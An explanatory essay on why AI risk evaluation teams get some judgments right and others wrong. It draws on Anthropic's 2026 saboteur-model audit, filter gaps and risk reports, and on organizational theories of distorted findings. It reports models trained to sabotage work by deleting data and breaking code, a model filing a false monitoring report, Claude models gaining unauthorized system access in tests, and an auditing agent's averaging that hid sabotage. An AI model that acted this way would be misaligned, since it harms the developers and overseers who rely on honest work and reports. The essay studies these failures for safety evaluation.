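# Why one AI evaluation team can produce both accurate and badly wrong risk judgments

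## What a risk judgment is and how its accuracy is measured

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and tendencies, such as skill at designing biological weapons or a readiness to work against their users. An evaluation team runs these tests and judges what harm a model could do. The team may belong to the developer or to a third-party evaluator, an outside organization (sometimes a government institute) that tests the developer's models or reviews its conclusions. The team's work leads to a risk judgment, which is a stated conclusion about how likely or how severe a harm is. A risk report is a document in which a developer presents its risk judgments and the argument for them.

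At the start of 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, got one danger right and another wrong within weeks. In January, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) described a blind test of the company's own auditing method in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of a Claude model and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. A human auditor, working with an automated auditing agent, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

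Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use the company's models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". At the time, the filters meant to block such help were not running on the platforms where outside workers chat with the models and rate them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered roughly 50,000 people. In August, Anthropic conceded that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

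Anthropic's staff caught a danger that colleagues had planted for them but overlooked one in their own systems. The way the work was organized may partly explain the difference, or the second case may just have been harder to judge.

### From a test result to a published sentence

A test result records what a model did, such as how many problems it solved or whether it deleted a file it should have left alone. Turning that observation into a risk judgment takes several more steps. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it could not turn test results into assessments of risk without detailed models of how a capability leads to harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) draw on older safety fields to distinguish risk analysis, which estimates how severe and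 how likely a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with a standard of what is acceptable. Only the estimate can be accurate or inaccurate, since the standard is partly a choice of values.

One finding from the summer of 2026 was that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's specialists then had to decide what this behavior implied about how likely a misaligned model, one acting in ways its makers would reject, was to contribute to a catastrophe. They argued from a series of numbered claims, including that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities. These claims implied a very low risk, but the published rating was "only low due to increased uncertainty", according to a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Anthropic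 Risk Report* (2026).

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, internal experts assess the risk and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release, and give final approval. Anthropic then publishes a redacted version. The Next Web reports that during the drafting in August, senior people argued both for and against raising the rating.

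Staff and methods mainly affect the early steps of this path, where a finding can be lost without any manager's involvement. In the January audit, the automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its notes on single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence against the other two. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. Pressure from the organization can affect every stage, including how someone sets the question before the first test, how much access and time the team gets during testing, and what other people change once they have the right to edit the draft.

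### Placement, approval and framing

Organizational placement means whom the evaluation team reports to, who pays it, and who controls its access and its members' careers. The labels "inside" and "outside" describe these relationships poorly. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. Some inside teams are fairly independent. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among the large developers, describes companies that separate assessors from the people who build the model and those who decide on its release, partly to shield technical experts from project pressure.

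The approval chain consists of the people who must accept, edit or pass on a finding before it reaches a decision-maker or the public. It can remove errors as well as add them, and in August 2026 the published rating was more cautious than the written argument required. A long chain also makes it harder to tell what the team's own judgment was. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on August 20 and finished the text on October 26, after internal and outside reviewers had commented on drafts, so scoring the final wording means scoring the reviewers as well as the team.

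The requester is the person or body that asks for the assessment and will use it. This may be a developer's leadership, a regulator, or a government minister. Requester framing is everything the requester does to shape the task, and it has five parts.

The wording of a risk question can reverse the answer even when the evidence is the same. Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons once referred to models that could "significantly help" dangerous actors; the newer text refers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company judged that its models might give significant help but did not meet the newer threshold. Scope can also affect a judgment. The February weapons judgment failed because nobody had listed the feedback platforms among the places to look. Scope also determines whether a team estimates the absolute risk from models of a given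 kind or only the marginal risk, meaning what one company adds to the danger that its competitors already create.

A deadline limits which testing methods a team can use. UK AISI estimates that light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, while full testing by outside experts and trials with human participants can take several weeks. A requester who allows ten days therefore rules out these stronger forms of evidence, even if unintentionally.

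Known preference is what the team believes the requester hopes to hear, even if the requester has given no instructions. Politicization means bending a finding toward that preference, either under orders or in anticipation of them. The term applies to companies as well as governments.

The burden of proof determines which side must make its case. Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that its systems will not cause catastrophe, which puts the burden on those who say a model is safe. Under the opposite rule, someone would have to prove danger before anything stopped. The two rules usually lead to the same conclusion when the evidence is good, but not when it is thin. For example, a team that cannot tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk can truthfully report "not shown to be safe" to one requester and "not shown to be dangerous" to another.

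### Scoring a judgment

To score a risk judgment one needs a stated probability, an event that clearly happens or doesn't, and a date on which to check. The standard measure is the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability, and count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = mean of (p − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

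Suppose a team judges ten separate harms at 5% each. If none occurs, each judgment contributes 0.05², so the average score is 0.0025. If three occur, those three judgments contribute 0.95² each and the other seven still contribute 0.05², so the average rises to 0.2725. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 the team would have scored by answering 50% every time. Answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

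That last team would also have been perfectly calibrated, because it said 30% and three of the ten events happened. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. But the team would have had no idea which three harms to worry about, whereas the January auditor could tell the saboteurs from the harmless models. Each saboteur adds less than 0.0009 to the auditor's total and each harmless model less than 0.25, so the score over five models is at worst about 0.10.

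Decision-makers often care less about the average error than about the kind of error. A miss is a harm that the team judged unlikely but that occurred, and a false alarm is a harm it judged likely but that did not occur. How many of each a team commits depends on the probability at which it starts to count a harm as likely. With that threshold at 50%, the January auditor made neither error. But the harmless models had also shown some warning signs (one of them gave a plainly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system), and an auditor with orders to stop any suspicious model might have stopped all five. The Brier score penalizes a miss at 5% and a false alarm at 95% equally. For a biological weapon, a miss is obviously worse, so a team that errs toward false alarms may serve its requester well even though its score is worse.

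Most published AI risk judgments are too imprecise for any of this arithmetic. The February report gave four ratings: "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for known weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. Its summary gives no number for any of them. "Very low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives a direction but no amount. An uneventful year could not contradict any of these ratings, and it is unclear how large a disaster would have to be to contradict one.

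There are reasonable grounds for rating risk in words. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can leave out uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. But the accuracy of verbal ratings can be checked only over many judgments, by seeing whether harms rated "low" occur more often than harms rated "very low". Too few catastrophes have happened to make this check for catastrophic risks.

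### True conclusions, supported conclusions and missing outcomes

How well a conclusion is argued does not settle whether it is true. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, even though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its separate conclusion that automated research posed very low risk, though that conclusion may still have been correct.

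The February weapons judgment is an awkward case of this kind. Anthropic later ran a model over every human message from the unfiltered period and had staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, so events have not contradicted the judgment that the risk was "very low". But the argument for that judgment failed because it left out a large group of people with unfiltered access, and the case for calling the judgment wrong rests on Anthropic's own revision.

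Ground truth is the later or independent fact used to score a judgment, and for catastrophes it hardly exists. If a team puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1% when the real figure is 1%, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens over ten years. In each year without the disaster, the team gets a Brier score of 0.000001, which is better than the 0.0001 it would have got with the correct figure. Ziosi and colleagues note that some dangers, such as loss of control over an AI system, have no relevant history.

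Precautions further reduce the evidence available for checking risk judgments. If a team warns of a danger and the developer adds safeguards, a year without harm is equally consistent with a correct warning and a false alarm. Anthropic does not plan to release a model known as Model 2, so whatever its reasons, nobody will learn what the public would have done with it.

Researchers rely on imperfect substitutes. They can plant dangers and know the right answers in advance, but the January saboteurs were not trained in concealment, so catching them provides little evidence about a model that hides. Incidents short of catastrophe are informative only if researchers know how small failures relate to large ones. Later reassessments help, but when the same company does them, the second judgment is made from the same position in the company and goes through the same approval chain as the first.

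### Explanations that need no organizational cause

Even if the scoring problem were solved and a team were clearly right on one question and wrong on another, several ordinary explanations would still be plausible alternatives to an organizational one.

The questions may differ in difficulty. In January the auditor had to sort five models. In February the drafters had to think of every way someone might reach a model without filters, which is an open-ended task. The drafters may also have had less evidence, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so reviewers never saw the traffic. The two tasks also require different expertise. Samuel Bowman, the January auditor, plays much the same role in Anthropic's real audits before release, whereas weapons safeguards require knowledge of biology, contractor vetting and software infrastructure. To attribute the difference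 to placement or approval, one would want to compare the same people answering the same question with the same evidence, changing only the organization around them.

Chance makes accurate risk judgments look wrong more often than people expect. If a team correctly assigns a 5% probability to each of ten unrelated harms, there is a 40% probability that at least one will happen, which will look like a blunder to outsiders. The probability of three or more happening is only about 1%, so that would be stronger evidence that the team's estimates were wrong.

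Finally, hindsight affects which cases people compare. American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion was wrong about weapons and right on most other questions, but it is famous for the error. Investigators who start from a known failure will find an approval chain and a requester with preferences, because nearly every assessment has both, including the accurate ones that nobody investigates. A fair comparison has to start from all of an institution's judgments, or from a sample chosen by a rule that someone set before learning the outcomes.

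## Theories of how reporting lines and approvals distort expert findings

Sociologists and economists have long studied what happens to a finding as it moves up an organization, the sociologists mostly through case histories and the economists mostly through small mathematical models. Both kinds of theory help guard against hindsight bias because they imply in advance which questions an evaluation team is likely to get wrong. An investigator can then look for those errors without starting from a famous failure.

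### Ranks, specialties and central offices

The American sociologist Harold Wilensky considered hierarchy, specialization and centralization the main structural causes of distortion in an organization's intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant any information that bears on the organization's decisions, from a spy's report to an accountant's cost estimate. He published *Organizational Intelligence* in 1967 and summarized its argument in an encyclopedia article that forms part of *Organizations*, by Blau, Perrow and colleagues.

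Hierarchy causes trouble because superiors judge subordinates partly on information that the subordinates supply. Subordinates have a motive to make that information look good, and they often can, because nobody else knows what they know. Wilensky mentions machinists who invented better cutting tools and hid them to keep control over the pace of work. Superiors also have reasons to ignore specialists, because relying on them weakens the superiors' authority. He expected the worst blockages in organizations with many ranks and a long promotion ladder that few people can climb. *Enemies of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post based partly on a chapter of the book, gives a military example. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, subordinate officers saw and understood the warning signs, but what they knew did not reach the chiefs of the Army and Navy.

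According to Wilensky, specialization may do even more damage. Departments hoard information that could help their rivals, and specialists who work far from decision-makers tend to produce answers those decision-makers cannot use. But rivalry can also help, because competing departments can give the decision-maker opposing cases. This benefit is lost if a committee forces them to agree on one text.

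Centralization is meant to bring scattered knowledge together, but it also creates an overloaded office, remote from its sources, that issues agreed estimates. These can hide strong disagreement, and they do not show how much weight each opinion had. Wilensky thought that dissenting footnotes only partly solve this, because they are also negotiated. The United States reorganized its intelligence around a central agency partly because of Pearl Harbor. In Wilensky's account, the unified judgments that followed gave leaders a false sense of security before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

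Wilensky did not want to abolish specialization, hierarchy or centralization. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence* (2010) gives the reasons for keeping them: difficult tasks need specialists, managers need a hierarchy to motivate and control staff, and coordination needs a center. Because all three remain, even a thorough reorganization leaves some distortion in place.

Wilensky describes a study that compared the accounting departments of seven companies, each with several plants. The arrangement that worked best put accountants inside the plants, under the factory manager, but let them look to the company's central accounting department for promotion. Working on site let them see the original records and win the trust of local managers. Being promoted through the central department gave them enough support to apply standards that a factory manager might dislike. For AI developers,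 this suggests seating evaluators beside the engineers who train a model and having someone else decide their pay and promotion. Separating evaluators from engineers completely protects the evaluators' careers but may leave them less informed about the model.

Wilensky also thought that users who demand quick, direct predictions on hard questions get hedged answers, then cite the hedges and the failed forecasts as a reason to ignore experts. But he expected urgent decisions to suffer less distortion than slow ones, because officials under pressure skip ranks and talk to whoever knows the subject. He contrasted the long, rank-conscious planning of the Bay of Pigs with the more open debate during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Two cases with known outcomes are thin support for this idea. For AI models, a short deadline also rules out stronger tests, and that loss has to be weighed against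 any gain from skipping layers of review.

He was most confident that the chance of failure rises with the number of ranks and units involved in a decision. He did not distinguish between a chain that approves proposals and one that carries warnings, though the difference matters a great deal.

### Doubts that drop out of the summary

In 1958, the American organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon described how information can be lost even when no one has a motive to distort it. In what they called uncertainty absorption, someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. Readers at the next level cannot see how strong the evidence was, so they treat the conclusion as a fact and build on it. The person closest to the evidence has then, in effect, made part of the decision.

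Suppose a developer's case for releasing a model rests on four claims: the model lacks a dangerous skill, the filters work, monitoring would catch misuse, and nobody can steal the model. Four teams examine one claim each, and each team is 90% confident and writes "yes". To a manager, four yeses look like a solid case. But if the claims are independent, the case has only about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of holding if it needs all four, and a 99.99% chance if any one is enough to prevent harm. The manager needs to know how confident the teams were and how the claims fit together, but can't learn either from four yeses, even if every team was honest and perfectly calibrated.

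Software can lose information in a similar way. The automated agent in Anthropic's January audit did so when it averaged its notes on individual conversations into one report.

Uncertainty absorption should do little harm when the evidence is strong, because there are few doubts to lose. When the evidence is thin, it can turn "we found nothing in two weeks" into "the model cannot do this". One team could therefore be accurate about a skill it tested directly and badly wrong about one it tested only briefly. Thin evidence alone could also produce that pattern. Uncertainty absorption is the better explanation if the team's notes contain doubts that the final risk report omits.

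### Drift without bad faith

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and two of her concepts have spread through accident research. Structural secrecy is the way an organization's ordinary division of labor and reporting lines keep safety information from people who need it. Normalization of deviance is a gradual process in which people come to see a breach of safety norms as normal because they have repeated it without disaster.

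Neither concept requires anyone to lie. In Vaughan's account, competent people sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and their organization had supplied the information and habits of thought that supported this belief. In the "amoral calculator" model, by contrast, managers knowingly weigh the gains from breaking a rule against the risk and choose to break it.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) applies these ideas to AI companies, drawing on *Challenger*, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators at the plant had learned to handle small faults informally, without systematic reporting, because nobody could treat every fault as a crisis. When a relief valve stuck open, confusing instrument readings misled them about the reactor's condition. Relevant knowledge existed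 in the system but did not reach people with the authority and understanding to act on it.

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the research on such failures and look for each one in AI development. Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China, and it shifts the burden of proof onto those who argue for caution. False assurance from prior success arises when a developer treats good benchmark scores and an uneventful release as proof that both the model and its tests were sound. Structural secrecy results from separating safety staff, product staff and leadership, so testers may document a danger and still have no power over the release. Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. Developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results.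 The expertise needed to check them also accumulates inside the companies, because it comes from building the models.

A record without disasters can rule out large, frequent dangers, but it is only weak evidence against rare ones. The paper therefore goes too far when it calls it a logically invalid inference to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. If a flaw would cause a disaster in one release out of five, the chance of twenty releases in a row without one would be about 1%, so a clean record of that length is good evidence against a flaw that severe. If a flaw would cause a disaster in one release out of a hundred, twenty releases would pass without one 82% of the time. Past success is even weaker evidence when each new model is more capable than the last.

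Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their argument proves little. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, but those cases cannot show how often organizations with the same features avoid disaster. Normalization is fully documented only after a failure. Departures of safety researchers and revisions of company policies fit their account but do not prove it, because they also fit a company that is learning under difficult conditions. The theory grew out of physical engineering, where an inspector can measure the wear on a seal, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning sign at all. AI developers also think and publish far more about such risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The paper also partly conflates companies and governments, which have different incentives.

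Under one proposed test, companies' revisions to their safety policies should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, and should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are normalizing risk. Two changes at Anthropic show how hard this test would be to apply. Its newer threshold for novel weapons is harder to meet than the old one, so it looks permissive, but its decision in August 2026 to raise the February rating for known weapons looks like learning. Deciding between the two accounts would require the dates of many such changes and the reasons for them.

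Structural secrecy implies that a team will make mistakes when another department holds the decisive fact. The missing weapons filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms would be an example if the staff who ran those platforms knew about the gap and the team that wrote the risk report did not. If nobody had noticed the gap, the error was an ordinary oversight.

### Rewards for agreeing

Economists start from individual incentives. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) considers a firm that wants its workers to put effort into finding things out but can evaluate them only through a supervisor's subjective opinion. The firm can compare a worker's finding with the supervisor's own. This can reward effort, because a diligent worker and a competent supervisor are looking at the same facts and should often agree. But if the worker learns what the supervisor thinks, agreeing becomes a safer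 way to get a good evaluation than reporting the truth.

A specialist's tests might suggest a 20% chance that a model could seriously help someone build a weapon, while she has heard that her manager puts it at about 4%. If she gives his figure three quarters of the weight and her own one quarter, she reports 8%. She may not consider this dishonest, since her manager may know something she does not. Deferring to him improves her report if the right figure is 4%, but if it is 20%, she has hidden most of the danger and he now believes that an independent expert roughly agrees with him.

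Conformity can therefore make the same team accurate on one question and badly wrong on another without any change in staff or methods. The team will tend to be wrong where its superior is wrong, but it will report what it found if the superior has no opinion or the team does not know it. This pattern could easily be mistaken for an effect of question difficulty, because superiors are also more likely to be wrong about hard questions. A developer could separate the two explanations by recording the team's estimate before the team hears anyone else's. If the estimate later moved toward the superior's without new evidence, that would point to conformity.

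The remedies have drawbacks. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to drop performance pay altogether so that workers stay honest, and that conformity makes centralized decisions more likely. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that direct monitoring of supervisors' decisions can also create yes men. They suggest this helps explain why firms use bureaucratic rules that everyone knows are inefficient to allocate rewards.

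*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes that a firm has to choose between effort and honesty. It describes "integrity contracts" under which a worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. If the paper is right, conformity comes from badly designed rewards and is not an inevitable result of having a boss. It is less clear how much such contracts would help a team whose members worry more about who will want to work with them in future than about their bonuses.

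### Why differing interests produce coarse ratings

A team and its reader may want different outcomes even if nobody rewards the team for agreeing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this situation. An informed sender with an interest in the outcome sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message does not itself make either party better or worse off, and the receiver cannot check it.

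In the simplest version, the danger of an AI model is a number t between 0 and 1, and the receiver initially considers every value equally likely. The evaluation team knows t. The receiver chooses a level of precaution y and wants it to equal t. The team wants slightly less precaution, t − b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred level:

Receiver's loss = (y − t)²

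Team's loss = (y − (t − b))²

Both sides know b. If the receiver believed every figure, the team would report t − b and get what it wanted. But the receiver would expect this and add b back, so the team would understate the danger further. Exact figures therefore cannot carry reliable information.

A team that wants less precaution than the receiver can report honestly in broad categories. Suppose the team says only "low" or "high", and the receiver sets precaution at the midpoint of the category named. For the arrangement to be stable, a team whose finding falls exactly on the boundary must not care which word it uses. Its preferred precaution, which lies b below the boundary, must then be halfway between the two midpoints, so the lower category has to be 4b wider than the upper one. The extra width discourages lying because a team that called a fairly high danger "low" would get even less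 precaution than it wants.

The same rule holds for any number of categories, each being 4b wider than the one above it. If the top category has width w and there are N categories, their widths must add up to 1:

N·w + 2b·N(N − 1) = 1

Since w must be greater than zero, N categories are possible only if 2b·N(N − 1) is less than 1. With a bias of 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through the case of a sender who leans low, as here. With three categories, "high" covers dangers from 0.87 to 1, "medium" from 0.53 to 0.87, and "low" from 0 to 0.53. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two categories are impossible, and the receiver does best to ignore the sender, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare.

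Even three uneven categories reduce the receiver's average squared error from about 0.083 without advice to about 0.016. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that, in this case, both the team and the receiver are better off when messages carry more information. The receiver already allows for the team's bias, so the team gains nothing from it on average.

In the model, a decision-maker who knows the team well, such as a chief executive, understands that "low" covers more than half the scale and so is not misled. The same rating may mislead members of the public who read it in a risk report and don't know about the team's bias.

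Published AI risk judgments tend to be expressed in a few broad words. This is weak evidence of differing interests, because honest specialists who cannot estimate a probability would also choose such words. It would be stronger evidence if a team used precise figures among themselves and vague words for the people above them.

The cheap talk result depends on assuming that messages have no direct consequences and that nobody can verify them. An evaluation team, however, can hand over transcripts and test scores. If the receiver knows that such evidence exists and can check it, a refusal to show it suggests bad news. A second adviser can also help. Wolitzky describes how a receiver might get honest reports from two informed advisers by responding to any disagreement with a decision that both dislike, though he adds that the simplest version of this threat may not be realistic.

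Cheap talk models also assume that the sender already knows the truth. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) instead models an adviser who chooses what to learn and must spend resources to learn it. The adviser then reports everything they learn. Any distortion comes from the choice of what to investigate, so a reviewer who compares the report with the test results will find no discrepancy. For an evaluation team, the tests it considered but never ran may reveal more about distortion than the edits to its draft.

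The need for approval can distort advice even when adviser and approver agree about which option is best. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a superior who can also reject them all. The adviser shares the superior's ranking of the projects but gives no weight to what the superior gains by rejecting them. To avoid a rejection, the adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better to the superior, although both would be better off with another. Similarly, an evaluation team that wants its company to adopt some safeguard might propose a filter that executives already like instead of a more effective restriction that they would probably refuse.

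### The arithmetic of approval

Organizations also distort findings because people make honest mistakes and the approval chain combines them. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 1986, compare two ways of arranging reviewers. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it. In what they call a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one reviewer accepts it. If each of two independent reviewers accepts a proposal with probability p, the probability that it goes ahead is

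both must accept: p²

either is enough: 1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose two reviewers decide independently, and each accepts 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If both must accept, 64% of the good proposals and 9% of the bad ones go ahead. If one acceptance is enough, 96% of the good ones and 51% of the bad ones do. Requiring both to accept therefore blocks more bad proposals but also more good ones.

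The better arrangement depends on how much the organization stands to lose. With 100 good and 100 bad proposals, and with a bad proposal losing as much as a good one earns, requiring both reviewers to approve lets through 64 good proposals and 9 bad ones, a net gain of 55. A single reviewer gives 50, and letting either reviewer approve gives 45. The two-reviewer rules differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether those disputed proposals are worth accepting. With equal stakes, they are worth accepting if more than about 57% of all proposals are good. If a bad proposal loses a hundred times what a good one earns, that threshold rises to 99.2%.

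This is a strong argument for layers of approval where a mistake could be catastrophic. A second reviewer who is no wiser than the first is still useful, as long as they sometimes catch what the first missed.

By the same arithmetic, layers of approval can block true warnings. Suppose an engineer finds a real danger and the warning must pass through four layers, each of which passes on a true warning with probability 0.8. The probability that it reaches executives is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If each layer passes on a false warning with probability 0.3, fewer than 1% of false warnings reach them. Executives would almost never receive a false warning, but they would have no direct way of knowing that most true warnings were being lost.

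A long chain can therefore prevent harm or permit it, depending on what happens by default. Sah and Stiglitz argue more generally that a hierarchy that must approve projects behaves like a polyarchy in which any member can veto them. The table below applies this to four people who independently judge an AI model. Each objects to an unsafe model with probability 0.8 and to a safe one with probability 0.3.

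| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| Release needs all four signatures | 0.2% | 24% |
| Any two objections stop release | 3% | 65% |
| Only a warning that passes all four stops release | 59% | 99% |

With equally skilled people, the company releases anywhere from almost none to more than half of its unsafe models, depending on the rule. Some companies may use the first and third rules at once, requiring many signatures for the formal decision and sending any warning through the same levels of management before anyone reconsiders. Adding a level makes formal approval harder to get, but it also makes a warning less likely to reach the people who could act on it. Wilensky's generalization about ranks therefore applies to the warnings but not to the signatures.

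The middle rule, a kind of committee, releases far more safe models than unanimous approval does and still stops about 97% of the unsafe ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) optimize both the number of reviewers and the required level of agreement, because each additional review takes time and money.

All these figures depend on reviewers making independent mistakes. If the second of two reviewers instead repeats the first one's verdict half the time and judges afresh the other half, requiring both to accept lets through 72% of good proposals and 19.5% of bad ones. These rates are halfway between those for two independent reviewers and those for one reviewer alone. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the second signature has no effect. In the four-signature example, copying half the time raises the share of unsafe models released from 0.2%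 to 4.3%. It also raises the share of warnings that get through from 41% to 58%, because each copied verdict removes a chance to stop them.

Reviewers make the same mistakes when they rely on the same tests, share the same training or depend on the same manager. A legally independent third-party evaluator who sees only the developer's summary may still repeat the developer's errors. If one executive appoints every reviewer and is a poor judge of people, every stage of review can suffer. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions* quotes a related finding by Sah and Stiglitz that the number of good managers varies less in a decentralized system.

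The numbers also depend on the assumption that each reviewer has fixed standards. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their standards, those in a hierarchy become more lenient because someone else will check the same proposal. This may be sensible rather than lazy, since two very strict reviewers would reject too many good proposals. A company that adds a layer of review therefore can't expect the existing layers to work exactly as before.

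The other is that each level tells the next only whether a proposal looks good or bad. A superior who also receives the evidence can correct a subordinate's mistake, and can notice that three weak warnings from different departments describe the same danger. Uncertainty absorption matters so much because an approval chain that passes on only conclusions adds up its members' mistakes instead of combining what they know.

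### Telling the theories apart

Several of these theories could explain the same mistaken sentence in a risk report, so an investigator needs the earlier documents to identify the cause. Private estimates that changed after a manager spoke suggest conformity. A decisive fact in another department's files suggests structural secrecy, and a clear warning that stopped at one level suggests that the length of the reporting chain was the problem. If the mistake is already in the first draft, and neither missing evidence nor a known preference explains it, the question may simply have been hard. The table lists what each theory predicts.

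| Theory | Organizational placement | Approval chain | Requester framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilensky on hierarchy, specialization and centralization | Evaluators do best when they work near the builders but look elsewhere for promotion | More ranks and departments mean more failures, though urgency reduces distortion | Demands for quick, direct predictions produce hedges that users then dismiss |
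| March and Simon on uncertainty absorption | Readers far from the raw evidence are overconfident | Each new summary removes more doubts | A yes-or-no question removes doubts at the start |
| Vaughan on structural secrecy and normalization | Teams err where another department holds the decisive fact | A company can follow every procedure and still drift | Past success shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution |
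| Prendergast on conformity | Errors follow the views of whoever controls rewards | Findings move toward the approver's known opinion | Teams report more honestly when they do not know what the requester thinks |
| Sobel and Crawford on coarse messages | The more a team's interests differ from its reader's, the less it can convey | Approvers who can check the evidence get more detail | Requests for exact figures fail unless someone can verify the answer |
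| Sah and Stiglitz on fallible reviewers | Reviewers who share sources or superiors add little | More signatures block more unsafe releases, and more layers block more true warnings | The default outcome determines which mistakes the chain multiplies |

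## Experiments that changed only who asked or who paid

If rewards and reporting lines distort findings, the same expert should judge the same evidence differently when working for someone else. Case histories rarely allow that comparison, but in an experiment researchers can give every expert the same evidence and randomly assign whom each one works for. If the groups' judgments then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from whatever the researchers changed.

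The main experiments on people come from forensic psychology, pollution control and accounting. Researchers have recently run similar ones on language models, which AI developers now use to help write and review risk reports.

### The same offenders, scored for opposite sides

When American courts decide whether to keep a sex offender confined after a prison sentence, the prosecution and the defense may each hire an expert to assess how dangerous the offender is. If each expert's assessment favors the side that hired them, working for that side may have biased them. But each lawyer may also have picked an expert whose assessments already tended to favor that side.

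Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues took that choice away from the lawyers in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop, and in exchange the experts agreed to do paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The 108 experts reviewed files on the same four real offenders. The researchers led a randomly chosen group to believe they were working for the defense and the rest to believe they were working for the prosecution.

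Each expert scored every offender on two standard instruments. The Static-99R is scored mostly from facts in the record, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires judgments of character, such as whether the offender lacks remorse. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80% of defense experts do. The effect was much larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, the more subjective instrument, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

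The experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts, the defense's experts or both shifted their scores. It also measured how much the experts disagreed, not how accurate they were, because the researchers did not compare the scores with later crimes.

The difference between the instruments suggests one way an evaluation team could be right and wrong at once. Allegiance has little room to affect a test score but a lot of room to affect a judgment of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, so the team might report its test results accurately and still slant the conclusion it draws from them. This also makes it harder to separate organizational explanations from question difficulty, because the questions that require the most judgment are both harder and more open to bias. Routine laboratory work may be open to bias too. In UVA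 Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, Murrie compared the result to recent evidence of bias in DNA and fingerprint analysis.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

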